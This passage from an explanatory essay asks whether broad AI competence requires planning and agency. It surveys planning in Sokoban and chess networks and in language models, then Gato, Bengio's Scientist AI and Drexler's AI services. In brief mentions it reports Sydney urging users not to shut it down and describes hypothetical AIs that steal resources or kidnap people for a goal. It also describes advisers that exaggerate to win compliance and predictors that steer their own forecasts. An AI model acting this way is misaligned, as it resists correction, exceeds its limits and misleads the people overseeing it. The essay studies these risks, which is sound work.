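The three layers have 96 "channels", each of which holds one number for every square. Taufeeque and colleagues found that 59 of them store planned paths. When they erased the stored contents of 37 path channels chosen at random, the network's solve rate fell by 41%. Erasing the 37 non-path channels lowered it by only 10.5%.

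The connections between path channels extend a plan from one square to the next. If a channel for "right" is active at one square, the connections activate it at the next square to the right, so they encode what moving right does. This is part of a world model, and the network learned it, whereas the world models in Richens and colleagues' experiment were built in.

Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which travel back along a path and erase it. When two routes compete for the same box, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins. This is a crude way of comparing alternatives by their predicted results. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same main mechanisms in four other training runs. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but when they used their findings to strengthen its path-extending connections by a factor of 1.4, it solved a 40-by-40 puzzle.

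Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues' term for a trained network that itself searches for ways to meet an objective. Its objective differs slightly from the training objective, which subtracted 0.1 points for every step. The values in the network's path channels don't reflect a path's length, and the network usually takes the shorter path because it connects first. One could dispute whether a pattern of positive and negative values counts as an explicitly represented objective, which Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires. Either way, the objective concerns only the current puzzle, so this isn't evidence of a standing goal.

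### Why would such a narrow system plan?

The Sokoban network does one thing. Like the spider-hunting *Portia*, it shows that planning can arise without broad competence.

Two features of the task probably help explain why. The researchers tested the network on layouts it had not trained on, so it couldn't rely on stored routes. Some pushes also can't be undone, so the network can't always rely on trial and error. Nothing in Sokoban reacts to the player the way the predator does in Mugan and MacIver's simulation, so planning can evidently be useful even when events are predictable.

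We can only guess how much irreversibility contributed, because Bush and colleagues did not train a matching network on a version of the game with an undo button. They found evidence of planning in a simplified Pac-Man game and in a network of a different design that played Sokoban. They say it remains unknown whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) measured how many more puzzles a network solved when it had eight extra steps to think. The benefit appeared within the first 70 million training steps, then grew for hard puzzles and shrank for medium ones. The network may have learned habits for the medium puzzles or learned to plan them more quickly.

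Jensen, Doohan and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex*, varied how much the rewards change while keeping the kind of task much the same. The prefrontal cortex is a brain region that animals need for planning in changing conditions. In all four of their tasks, an agent moves around a space to collect rewards:

| What changes | Learner that stores a value for each place | Learner that also knows how places connect |
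|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| The goal moves between trials | Does poorly | Succeeds |
| The goal moves during a trial | Does poorly | Does poorly |
| Every place's reward changes at each moment | Does poorly | Does poorly |

Jensen and colleagues designed a network that handles all four by simultaneously representing where it expects to be at several future moments. Ordinary recurrent networks learned the same solution when trained on the changing tasks. This result supports the idea that changing conditions favor planning, although the tasks made planning easier by supplying the future rewards as an input.

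### Planned rhymes in Claude

Language models have a much broader range of abilities, and their basic training only rewards them for predicting the next word. In 2025, Anthropic researchers asked whether the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku plans ahead when it writes a rhyme. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The researchers found that features (patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognizable concepts) for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line began. This suggests that the model was not improvising until the last word and then looking for a rhyme. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model often wrote a line that ended in "habit", and the words leading up to it changed as well. When they inserted the feature for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 poems,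 the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time.

This meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions, and the presence of two candidates at once suggests that the model had alternatives. But the researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, perhaps because their method missed some. In *What's the plan?* (2026), Maar, Paperno and colleagues also object that the evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from one closed model, so outsiders can't reproduce it.

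### "An" before "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen studied five open Qwen-3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. In their simplest test, a model had to continue a sentence such as "Someone who handles financial records is". If the answer is "accountant", the next word should be "an", so the model's choice of article has to depend on a word it has not yet written.

All five models usually chose "a" when it was correct. The two smallest always chose "a", even when the answer was a word like "accountant". The 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models did better, but only the 14-billion-parameter model reliably chose "an" when it should have.

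In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" activated other features that make "an" more likely. Switching off the features for the planned word made the model less likely to output "an". The 4-billion and 8-billion models had similar features, and multiplying their activity by five made these models much more likely to output "an" where they had previously failed to. The smaller models therefore seem to have the beginnings of the same mechanism. The changes had almost no effect where "a" was correct, perhaps because "a" is more common and a model can output it by default.

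Hanna and Ameisen doubt the simpler explanation that the model treats "an accountant" as a single expression, because the models also planned in sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there is 1", where the choice of "is" depends on the result of a subtraction.

The models planned much less in rhyming couplets. Near the end of the second line, the larger models typically retrieved the rhyme sound from the first line. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the features for that sound at the end of the first line, the 14-billion-parameter model produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for ordinary rhymes. This is forward planning by their definition.

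To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from lines written with and without the change, then had the altered model complete both sets. It produced the new rhyme about equally often in each, so the altered lines did not lead up to that rhyme any better than the originals. A few features in the larger models did set up short phrases such as "in the night", but even the 14-billion-parameter model seldom planned several words ahead.

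### Do smaller models plan too?

Maar and colleagues reached a different conclusion about how widespread planning is. They tested 23 open models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. For each pair of rhyme sounds, they calculated the average difference in internal activity between first lines ending in one sound and those ending in the other. Adding this difference at the end of a first line usually switched the rhyme, and the words before the rhyme changed too. A similar change at the end of a question shifted the model's choice between "a" and "an" before it wrote the answer. These interventions worked in all 23 models, and planning was stronger in larger models and in those with further training to follow instructions.

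The studies disagree partly because they used different measures. Maar and colleagues looked for any shift in the expected direction, while Hanna and Ameisen also asked whether a model reliably got the article right. Adding a strong signal shows that a model can respond to a plan, but not that it would have formed one by itself. However, Maar and colleagues also tested second lines that the models had written without interference. They removed the first line and the final word, then asked each model to fill in the missing word. In every model, the new word had the original rhyme more often than chance would predict, so the rest of the second line led toward that rhyme.

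*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested 14 models from three families and showed that probes can be misleading. In the largest model of each family, a probe could detect information about the coming rhyme at the line break. The researchers then replaced the activity at the line break with activity from a poem with a different rhyme. This switched the rhyme in up to 63% of attempts in Gemma-3-27B, but had almost no effect in any other model, including Llama-3.1-70B, which is more than twice as large. Those models kept using the last word of the first line instead.

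Ma and Rui used only five pairs of poems, and Maar and colleagues had found that the smaller Gemma2 9B also uses the line break. Still, size alone evidently doesn't determine whether a model moves its plan to the start of the new line. A model that keeps drawing on "fright" has the sound it needs to rhyme with, but it may not yet have selected "night".

*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also found little foresight over longer stretches of reasoning. The study used probes on models that write out their reasoning, across 12 kinds of task. In one task, the model had to decide whether a digit appears an odd or even number of times in a list. The probe's accuracy in predicting the answer stayed near 50%, the level of guessing, until the model had counted the last digit, when it rose above 90%. On easier tasks, the probes found a rough hint of the answer much earlier.

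These results show that the models usually don't work out hard answers in advance, but they could still have a plan. A person can plan to count every digit and then check the total without knowing what it will be. A model can also plan in its written reasoning, by listing options and comparing them, which gives it less need for a hidden plan.

### Why would predicting words lead to planning?

*Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) builds on a mathematical result by Mathieu Blondel and colleagues showing that learning to predict the next word is in principle equivalent to learning to score whole sequences. A perfect predictor would therefore consider how a sentence could continue before choosing its first word. The paper argues that real models fall short partly because they learned from human text but have to continue text they wrote themselves.

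Hanna and Ameisen describe how next-word training weakens the pressure to plan. A model that wrongly predicts "a" is still given the correct "an" before it has to predict "accountant", so the mistake doesn't carry forward. Reinforcement learning may favor planning more, because it makes a model continue from its own words, and an early mistake can then spoil what follows, as a wrong move can in Sokoban.

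Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (a different Hanna), asked when training would favor "thoughts", which are actions that change only a system's internal state. A thought takes time, so it has to improve what follows. If v is the reward the system can expect after the thought, q is the reward it can expect from its best immediate action, and γ is the discount for waiting one step, training favors the thought when

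γv > q.

For example, if γ = 0.9, v = 0.7 and q = 0.5, thinking is worth γv = 0.63 and acting at once is worth 0.5. But v can exceed q only if the system already has some useful behavior for the thought to trigger. Hanna and Corrado suggest that systems may get such behaviors from training on several tasks, which would directly link breadth to thinking.

Researchers tested this on a 5-by-5 grid. A network first learned to go to one corner after the signal A and to the opposite corner after the signal B. It then had to learn to visit both corners in order. When the network could produce the signals itself, it learned to output A, go to the first corner, output B, and go to the second. It learned much faster than a network that had the same initial training but could not produce the signals. Networks without that training never learned the task.

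This experiment comes closer than the others to testing breadth, but it compares a network prepared on two tasks with one that had no preparation. A network that had practiced one task for the same amount of time would have been a better comparison. The signals also work by triggering habits, so the network doesn't have to predict or compare consequences.

### What can take the credit?

None of these studies varied breadth while holding everything else constant:

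| Study | What varied | What stayed much the same |
|---|---|---|
| Bush and colleagues | Amount of training, time to think | One game |
| Jensen and colleagues | How much rewards change | Moving around a space |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Model size, how far ahead the planned word is | One family of models |
| Maar and colleagues | Model size, family, instruction training | Rhymes and short answers |
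| Ma and Rui | Model size, family | Rhymes |
| Xu and colleagues | Kind of task, two models | Written reasoning |
| Hanna and Corrado | Earlier training, access to signals | The final task |

The trend with size is hard to interpret because larger language models are usually competent at more things. They might plan more because of that breadth, or because they have more capacity for the mechanisms that planning requires. Hanna and Ameisen favor something like the second explanation. They suspect that backward planning is hard to learn, so models learn it only after exhausting simpler ways to improve their predictions.

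If so, the compression argument needs to be qualified. Small networks may be the first to need planning, but among the Qwen-3 models, the largest planned most reliably. A network may therefore also need to be a certain size before it can learn to plan.

The language models also don't seem to have the single, reusable search procedure that Wentworth expected. Hanna and Ameisen found separate mechanisms for articles and couplets, and Maar and colleagues found that rhymes and answers to questions rely on different parts of a model. Training on a huge range of text seems to have produced several small planning skills, each for a common situation. Larger models may combine these skills, but broad competence did not produce a general ability to plan in the models studied.

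## Which AI systems are broad but do not act as agents?

A broad system that neither planned nor pursued a goal of its own would refute the claim that breadth requires agency. The best-known candidates are language models trained only to predict text. DeepMind's Gato copied experts at hundreds of tasks, and a chess network reached a high level without searching through moves. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio wants to build a "Scientist AI" that would have extensive knowledge but no goals of its own.

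### Models that only predict text

A "base model", such as GPT-3, is a network that developers have trained only to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. To produce a paragraph or a page, a short program repeatedly runs the model, picks one of the likely next words and adds it to the text. The program then stops, and the model doesn't run again until somebody sends more text.

Such models can do many things they weren't separately trained to do, including play chess. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, which learned by predicting text and then had some training to follow instructions, is close to a base model. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) found that it could solve 66.5% of 10,000 chess puzzles. The same model could draft a letter or explain a tax form.

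A base model has no obvious standing goal. It keeps no memory between requests, so it has nothing left to pursue after it finishes a poem. It also seems to fail the test in *Discovering Agents*, under which an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. Suppose a model learns from a clinic's records, in which staff text every patient the day before a visit. If the model's texts began to keep patients at home, retraining it on the same records would still produce a model that sends them. It might stop if its prompt mentioned the empty waiting room, but only because it would be imitating people, who usually change what they do when they notice such a problem.

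It is less clear whether base models plan, because language models sometimes choose a word to prepare for a later one. Base models are therefore good evidence that broad competence doesn't require a standing goal, but weaker evidence that it doesn't require planning.

### How the 2012 prediction fared

By 2023, people could compare Karnofsky's prediction of broad, tool-like AI with real systems. One participant in the debate thought both sides had been fairly wrong. Single systems were useful for far more things than supporters of tool AI had expected, but they were also "extremely non-agentic", and the participant had expected such general ability to require agency. Others disagreed and pointed to Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot that tried to persuade some users not to shut it down. A third view was that GPT-4, though able to pass the law school entrance exam, still showed much less agency than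 expected, since evaluators had to coax it into doing things it should have been able to do.

Karnofsky seems to have been right that a broad tool was possible and that one would arrive early. But a language model continues a text instead of producing the scored options his tool was supposed to display.

*Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* also discussed whether a broad system would pursue an instruction to extremes. In 2017 Soares had described how hard it would be to get an AI to fill a cauldron without, for example, flooding the room. One contributor expected that a robot run by a language model would soon just fill the cauldron, and stop if asked. Another suggested that these models had learned what people mean by such requests from imitating people. The robot was hypothetical, and the first contributor still considered deception and power-seeking valid concerns.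 But chatbots already handled most ordinary requests this way, which suggests that a broad system can complete a task without taking it to extremes.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak argued that training a network to predict a fixed set of data is hard to beat as a way of turning computation into intelligence. By his account, 99.9% of the computation used to build GPT-3.5 went to predicting text, and a light "adapter" then turned the result into a useful chatbot. Barak expected people to build agents as well, but thought those agents would rely on large predictors for most of their intellectual work.

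GPT-3 counts against Gwern's argument that systems which choose their own data will be more intelligent, since it learned from data that people had collected for it. However, if the last 0.1% of a model's training computation teaches it to finish what it starts, leaving out that training could reduce the model's usefulness by much more than 0.1%.

Gwern replied to the skeptics that language models contain a huge amount of agency, because they learn to imitate the people who wrote their training text. These models write plans nobody asked for, and can usefully control robots without further training. Within weeks of GPT-3's release in June 2020, somebody connected it to a computer's command line and tried to make it run by itself. Internet access, plugins and startups devoted to AI agents soon followed.

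This history is strong evidence about what people choose to build. It also shows that they had to add little to make a model act as an agent, mainly a prompt with a goal and a loop that returned the result of each action to the model. But they did have to add these, and GPT-3 was already broad without them.

Gwern's point about imitation is harder to answer. If a language model's breadth comes from text by people who planned and pursued goals, the model shows that a broad system can run without a goal of its own, but not that such breadth could arise without agents to learn from. Gato and the chess network raise the same problem, which is easier to study in their case because the experts they copied were mostly computer programs.

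### Gato copied hundreds of experts

*A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) describes Gato, a single network with about 1.2 billion parameters trained on 604 tasks. Gato played Atari games, moved simulated bodies, captioned photographs, chatted and stacked blocks with a real robot arm. The researchers converted all the data, including words, image patches and joint movements, into sequences of numbers, and Gato learned to predict the next word or action in each sequence. For the simulated control tasks, the examples came from specialist programs trained by reinforcement learning, and the researchers favored episodes that earned at least 80% of the specialist's score.

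Before each control task, Gato received part of a demonstration, which showed it what the task was. On a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is the expert's score, it scored above 50 on more than 450 of the 604 tasks. It did at least as well as the average human at 23 Atari games. A version trained only on Atari did so at 44, so breadth reduced performance, at least for a network of that size.

Gato is an agent in a loose sense, because it takes a series of actions and each depends on what it has just observed. But its training never rewarded it for bringing about an outcome. It does what an expert would probably have done next, and it has no standing goal, since the task comes from the demonstration. Reed and colleagues did not test whether it plans internally. It might, because one of its tasks was Sokoban, a puzzle game in which other networks have learned to plan.

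Gato could not perform new tasks without further training. Reed and colleagues kept four tasks out of its original training. Ideally, a demonstration of each task would have been enough for Gato to continue by itself, but it could not take in a long enough demonstration. The researchers therefore trained it further on each task, using a smaller version to save computation. Earlier training on all the other data gave the best results on two tasks, swinging up a pole and assembling an object. On a third, foraging for apples, earlier training on similar tasks was enough. On the last, a boxing game, a network with no earlier training seemed to do better than any that had it.

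Transfer worked better on a real robot. Gato had learned to stack red blocks on blue ones. The researchers then gave it some simulated demonstrations of stacking blue on green and 500 real ones, which took 2 hours and 45 minutes to collect. Gato succeeded 60% of the time, while a network trained from scratch succeeded once in 200 attempts. *RoboCat* (2023) describes a later system for robot arms that largely followed Gato's training procedure. That system still needed 100 to 1,000 demonstrations for each new task on a real robot.

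Gato is therefore good evidence that imitation can cover hundreds of prepared tasks in one network, but it provides little evidence about unprepared tasks, where habits should fail if the arguments for planning are right. Its weak transfer might also be partly due to its size, which the researchers limited so that Gato could control a robot in real time.

### Chess without search

The strongest chess programs search through many possible continuations before they move. Ruoss and colleagues wanted to know how well a network could play without doing this. They took 10 million human games and used Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess program, to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years. They then trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict them.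 To play, the network scores each legal move a in the position s, and the program picks the best:

a* = argmax<sub>a</sub> Q(s, a).

In fast games on the website Lichess, the network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 against people and a rating of 2299 against other programs. It also solved 95.4% of the puzzles. Memorization can't explain the puzzle result, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in its training.

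But the network sometimes failed to finish games it was winning. Once several moves all had a predicted chance of winning near 100%, the predictions barely distinguished between them, and the network kept no record of the plan its earlier moves had followed. It could switch back and forth between two ways to win and complete neither. The researchers fixed this by letting Stockfish, a program that searches, choose among the top five moves when all of them scored above 99%. The network therefore relied on search to follow a plan through in these positions.

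Search also still made programs stronger. Ruoss and colleagues held a tournament that gave these ratings:

| System | Rating without search | Rating with search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2418 | 2858 |
| The 270-million-parameter network | 2299 | Not tested |
| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds per move | Not tested | 2711 |

Search added 440 points to Leela's rating. A player who is D points stronger should score, on average,

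1 / (1 + 10<sup>−D/400</sup>),

so Leela with search should win about 93% of the points against Leela without it. Search still had a place at the top in 2026. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela, although on a different scale.

Ruoss and colleagues claim only that their network does no explicit search, which isn't quite the same as claiming that it doesn't plan. They also trained smaller networks in three ways. One predicted Stockfish's move directly from the position, the clearest case of habit, and solved 65.7% of a smaller set of puzzles. Another scored positions, so the program planned one move ahead by comparing the scores of the positions each legal move would lead to. It solved 77.5%. A third scored moves directly, like the 270-million-parameter network, and solved 83.3%. The researchers attribute much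 of the third network's lead to having more training data, so these figures don't show how much looking ahead helps.

A network could also look ahead within its layers. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) mentions research on lookahead inside an earlier chess network. So a system without a search program may still do something like a search.

Either way, this network only plays chess, so it can't be a counterexample to the claim that broad competence forces AI systems to use judgment and act as agents. But it supports Carlsmith's warning against assuming that a machine needs an ability because people use it. It also suggests that a large network with enough examples can use learned responses to cope with an opponent that reacts to every move.

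Those examples came from Stockfish, which had done the searching beforehand. Similarly, the habit-driven prey in Mugan and MacIver's simulation followed routes that a planner had found. Ruoss and colleagues think a network trained this way is unlikely to do much better than the program that supplies its data. A system that copies a planner can therefore work without planning as it runs, but only at tasks that some planner has already done well.

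### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Bengio is trying to design a broad system to have no goals. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, treat agency as a matter of degree that depends on a system's intelligence, how strongly it pursues goals, and what it can do in the world. They want a system that is very intelligent but hardly pursues goals and can do very little in the world. Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, in 2025 to build it. In *Introducing LawZero*, he compares the system to a psychologist who can study a sociopath without acting like one.

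LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* explains the design, which works roughly like this:

1. **Separate facts from claims.** The developers convert their data into statements. Direct measurements, the results of computations and proven theorems count as facts. Almost everything else becomes a record that somebody said something, so "Red is the best color" becomes "This person said that red is the best color".
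2. **Train a Predictor.** Given a context x and a statement y, it estimates the probability that y is true in light of the data D, so Q(y | x) ≈ P(y | x, D). For "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", the answer might be 0.05.
3. **Ignore the effects of answers.** Training scores the Predictor only on how well it explains a fixed set of data, and never on what happens after it answers.
4. **Check each answer before releasing it.** Ordinary code around the Predictor, called the scaffold, asks it how much the answer would raise the risk of some specified harm. If the increase is too large, the scaffold withholds the answer.

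Separating facts from claims is meant to stop the Predictor picking up human drives from human text. The Predictor has to explain why people write about wanting power, but it gets no reward for writing such text itself.

Ignoring the effects of predictions addresses a different danger, that a system might make its own predictions come true. In LawZero's example, a Brazilian player who has to predict the result of a World Cup match could guarantee a correct prediction by forecasting a loss and then playing badly. Training on a fixed record of past matches can't reward this, because predictions can't change those results. The rule also answers part of Yudkowsky's 2012 objection that a tool scored on outcomes might give false reports to steer its users.

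For the final check, the scaffold compares the probability of a harm H with and without the answer:

Δ = logit P(H | release) − logit P(H | withhold), where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)).

In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that the steps would work and a 30% chance that telling the user this would lead to harm. If the risk without the answer were 1%, Δ would be about 3.7, and any threshold below that would block the answer.

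Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, also derive a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

Here R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of accuracy before training, and C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. They argue that R should be small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and that C should be small because training never rewards harmful effects.

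The argument about C is the more doubtful one. It rules out a direct reward for steering the world, but a Predictor might still learn a procedure for planning as a by-product of forecasting what people will do. Using the procedure to forecast people's choices would not make the Predictor an agent, but an accident of training could lead it to use the procedure for something else. C is supposed to account for such accidents, and nobody has yet measured it for a real system.

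Some forecasts also affect what they predict. Suppose that publishing a 5% chance of a bank run would calm depositors, while publishing a 90% chance would start a run. Both forecasts could be accurate, so we can't choose between them based on accuracy. Bengio and colleagues leave this choice to the scaffold, which could choose the safer forecast by a rule that people can inspect.

By late 2026, LawZero had not shown a working Scientist AI. The 2026 safety paper lists requirements for separating facts from claims, but doesn't provide a finished method. *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reported in July that LawZero had about 40 staff and that its immediate goal was a guardrail for other companies' models. In September, Canada and Germany promised up to $300 million (Fortin, 2026, *ALL IN 2026*). Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, from November,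 says that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Scientist AI is therefore still a proposed counterexample, and nobody knows yet how broad or accurate it would be.

### Asking it what to do

Even a finished Scientist AI could become part of an agent. On the morning of the flood, the clinic's receptionist could ask it for the probability that both urgent patients will be seen by noon if the infant goes first, and then if the man with the leaking wound does. The receptionist would still decide. But a program could ask the same question about every option, carry out the best one, report what happened and ask again. It would choose

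a* = argmax<sub>a</sub> Q(goal | a, events so far).

This is the same calculation that Karnofsky's tool does, except that the program then acts on the result. The program and the Predictor together would be an agent, even though the Predictor itself would be unchanged.

Bengio and colleagues themselves warned in 2025 that somebody could turn the system into an agent by asking it how to achieve a goal and continually feeding back the results. They looked to guardrails, security and laws to prevent misuse. The 2026 safety argument doesn't cover agents built on the Predictor. LawZero says in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) that it is researching agentic extensions. *AI Safety* (2026) describes a version in which the scaffold receives a goal, develops a plan and proposes actions.

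The objection is right about the combined system, but it doesn't show that the Predictor was already an agent, because the goal comes from the user and the loop is in code that people can read and stop. Carlsmith's divided chief executive also plans only as a whole. A design like this could therefore keep a standing goal out of the broad component, but to handle a flood without a receptionist, the system would still have to plan.

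Keeping all of the planning in readable code may also be hard. The program can't get predictions for every possible sequence of actions, so something has to suggest the promising ones. In an overview of the design, LawZero gives the creative work to a "generator" and has a neutral estimator check its ideas. If developers trained a generator on which of its suggestions achieved the user's goals, they would be rewarding it for consequences, which they avoid doing with the Predictor.

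## Can many narrow AI services together cover a wide range of work?

A Scientist AI would be a single broad system without goals of its own. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposes doing without the single broad system too. In his model, which he calls "comprehensive AI services", no component has to be able to do everything, because the breadth comes from having many services and a way to make more of them. Drexler wrote the report between 2016 and 2018, when most AI systems did one thing each.

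### Services that build services

No fixed set of services could be comprehensive, since people keep wanting new things. Drexler therefore includes services whose task is to develop other services. Some work out what a customer wants and ask for clarification. Others design, train and test a system that might provide it, and others monitor the system in use and improve it. He argues that AI could eventually do all of this:

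1. Advances in AI will make it possible to automate more and more human tasks, and eventually all of them.
2. Developing AI consists of human tasks.
3. Therefore AI will eventually be able to automate the development of AI.

Progress could then speed up without any system rewriting itself. A translation service, for example, would not have to contain the systems that built it. However, the first premise holds only if AI can take over whatever judgment those tasks involve. The argument shows that rapid progress doesn't require self-modifying agents, but it doesn't show that the services could work without planning.

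Drexler pictures all possible tasks as points in a space, with similar tasks close together. Each service covers a region of the space, as a tile covers part of a floor. To find a service for a new job, a system could turn the job's description into a list of numbers q, and compare it with a list k that describes each service:

similarity = (q · k) / (|q| |k|).

The comparison gives a value close to 1 when the two lists of numbers point in nearly the same direction, and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Online shops already use this kind of comparison to match customers with products. If no existing service covers the job, a slower group of services trains a new system for it. If that fails too, a still slower group researches how to train one.

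In Drexler's model, an agent is one kind of service a customer can order. He expects people to want systems that plan and act in the world, such as self-driving cars, but he claims that nobody needs an all-purpose agent to get the benefits of AI. No single service uses every ability, and an agent that could do everything would have to contain the same functions as the separate services, in a form that is harder to inspect.

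Drexler also acknowledges that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. He thinks people will probably build general agents unless somebody prevents it, and that services working together might unintentionally start to behave like an agent. So he rejects the claim that broad competence requires AI systems to be agents, but partly accepts the claim that people will choose to build them that way.

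### Splitting up a plan

Large projects still need plans, so Drexler divides the planning. In an essay on what he calls "open agencies", Drexler proposes roughly this arrangement:

1. Several models receive a goal and propose different plans. Most of the proposals end up in the trash.
2. Other models criticize and compare the proposals.
3. People choose a plan, with advice from AI.
4. Separate systems carry out parts of the plan, each with its own budget and schedule.
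5. Monitoring systems report the results, and people revise the plan.

Soares had worried that a superintelligent system assigned to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. In his 2019 report, Drexler replies that medical research is already divided into many tasks, including developing techniques, running experiments, reviewing proposals and treating patients. Different systems could automate these tasks, and none would need "cure cancer" as its goal. Regulators and ethics rules already require human oversight at several points.

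In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, the economist Robin Hanson quotes a response from Peter McCluskey, who expected human checks on each subtask to delay a cure by hours or perhaps months. McCluskey couldn't think of a realistic case where such a delay would create a strong incentive to use an agent instead, but he thought this one came uncomfortably close.

The arrangement also depends on honest proposals. To address Yudkowsky's worry about misleading reports, Drexler proposes changing how the adviser is scored. Let V be the value of the result if the client follows the advice, and p the probability that the client follows it. If rejected advice is worth nothing, an adviser scored on results will try to maximize pV. Suppose a plan is worth 10 points, and the client follows it half the time if the adviser describes it honestly and 90% of the time if the adviser exaggerates. Exaggerating raises the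 adviser's expected score from 5 to 9. If the score is V alone, the adviser gets 10 either way and gains nothing by exaggerating. Drexler warns that competition could still favor persuasive advisers, because customers may buy whatever advice appeals to them most.

Drexler writes in his essay on open agencies that "division of labor does not imply division of competence", meaning that the same very capable AI model could fill every role. Each service would then have a narrow assignment but broad abilities. This change makes his account of AI services easier to defend, but it gives up the more interesting claim that narrow abilities add up to broad ones.

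### One general model, adapted to many jobs

In his 2019 report, Drexler found it hard to imagine what it would mean for a single system to generalize across the full range of human knowledge. He thought it implausible that training one undifferentiated system would be the best way to get both witty conversation and skillful driving. Within a few years, developers were training one large model on general data and then adapting it to particular jobs, which gave him a reason to give up that view.

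The economics explain why. Suppose training a separate system for each of n tasks costs c per task. A general model costs F to train, and a per task to adapt. The general model is cheaper overall when

F + na < nc, or n > F / (c − a).

If a separate system for each task costs $10 million, and a general model costs $1 billion plus $100,000 to adapt it to each task, the general model is cheaper for 102 or more tasks. Each further task then costs a hundredth as much as building a separate system, so automation could spread quickly across an economy rather than one task at a time. Most services would also be built on the same few general models, so a flaw in one model could appear in thousands of services.

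This objection is a little unfair to the 2019 report, which did suggest adapting an existing service when it was a near match for a new task. But Drexler did not predict there that the best starting point for nearly every task would be the same model. In *Orchestrating Intelligence*, an essay from June 2025, he admits that he had no idea how strong and general language models could become. He now includes large models in the system as specialists in general work: understanding requests, keeping track of context and directing smaller models specialized in particular fields.

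He also has an economic argument for keeping the smaller models. The cost of training a language model grows roughly with the square of its size, because a larger model needs more computation for each word and more words to learn from. The computation for one model with 500 billion parameters could therefore train 100 models with 50 billion each, or 10,000 with 5 billion each. In general, k smaller models that share the budget of one model of size N have a combined size of

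k × N/√k = √k × N.

So 100 models have ten times the total capacity of the large one, and each costs less to run. The calculation doesn't account for overlap between the models. Each would have to learn grammar, arithmetic and basic facts about the world, so much of the extra capacity would hold copies of the same knowledge. Drexler also notes that specialized models need experts to choose their data and check their answers, which has so far made general ones easier to scale up.

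In *Framework for a Hypercapable World* (January 2026), Drexler restates his view and says that events have supported it. He writes that systems with many components have become dominant and that directing those components has become a central problem. He adds that most "agentic" products organize work on a task instead of pursuing goals of their own.

The first of these observations is weaker evidence than it seems. In *AI System to Model Innovation*, Schiestle and Imbrie describe "compound AI systems" as sets of distinct components that include at least one AI model. A single language model with a search engine and a loop that keeps it running fits that description, and so does nearly every AI agent. The popularity of compound systems therefore shows that models work better with tools, but not that breadth comes from the tools. In Drexler's own example, a biomedical system called Biomni,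 a general language model decides which of 150 specialized tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases to use.

### Finance models and general models

Finance is a good place to compare general and specialized models, because companies have the money and data to train specialized ones. *BloombergGPT* (2023) describes a 50-billion-parameter model trained on financial and general text. Its developers argued that general models could not replace specialized ones. Two months later, *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (2023) cited studies in which general models beat specially tuned ones at some tasks.

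He, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, tested both kinds on 973 financial documents, mostly in Chinese, with 4,123 planted errors. Some errors were as simple as an impossible date. Others required comparing distant passages, such as a claim of 10.9% growth and a table that shows 5.7%. A model had to find the sentence and name the type of error. The score, F1, combines precision P, the share of reported errors that were real, with recall R, the share of real errors that the model found:

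F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

| Reviewer | Type | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fin-R1 | Finance model | 3.19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | General model | 9.85 |
| Dianjin-R1-7B | Finance model built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 15.81 |
| Qwen3-8B, without written reasoning | General model | 17.44 |
| Qwen3-8B, with written reasoning | General model | 39.99 |
| GPT-4o | General model | 48.34 |
| People | Human comparison | 63.63 |

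Specialized training helped Dianjin, but Qwen3, a newer general model of about the same size, scored more than twice as high. Without written reasoning, Qwen3 did only slightly better than Dianjin, so its lead probably came more from how it reasoned than from what it knew about finance. GPT-4o's score may be too high because GPT-4o wrote and filtered the errors, but that doesn't explain Qwen3's lead over the specialists.

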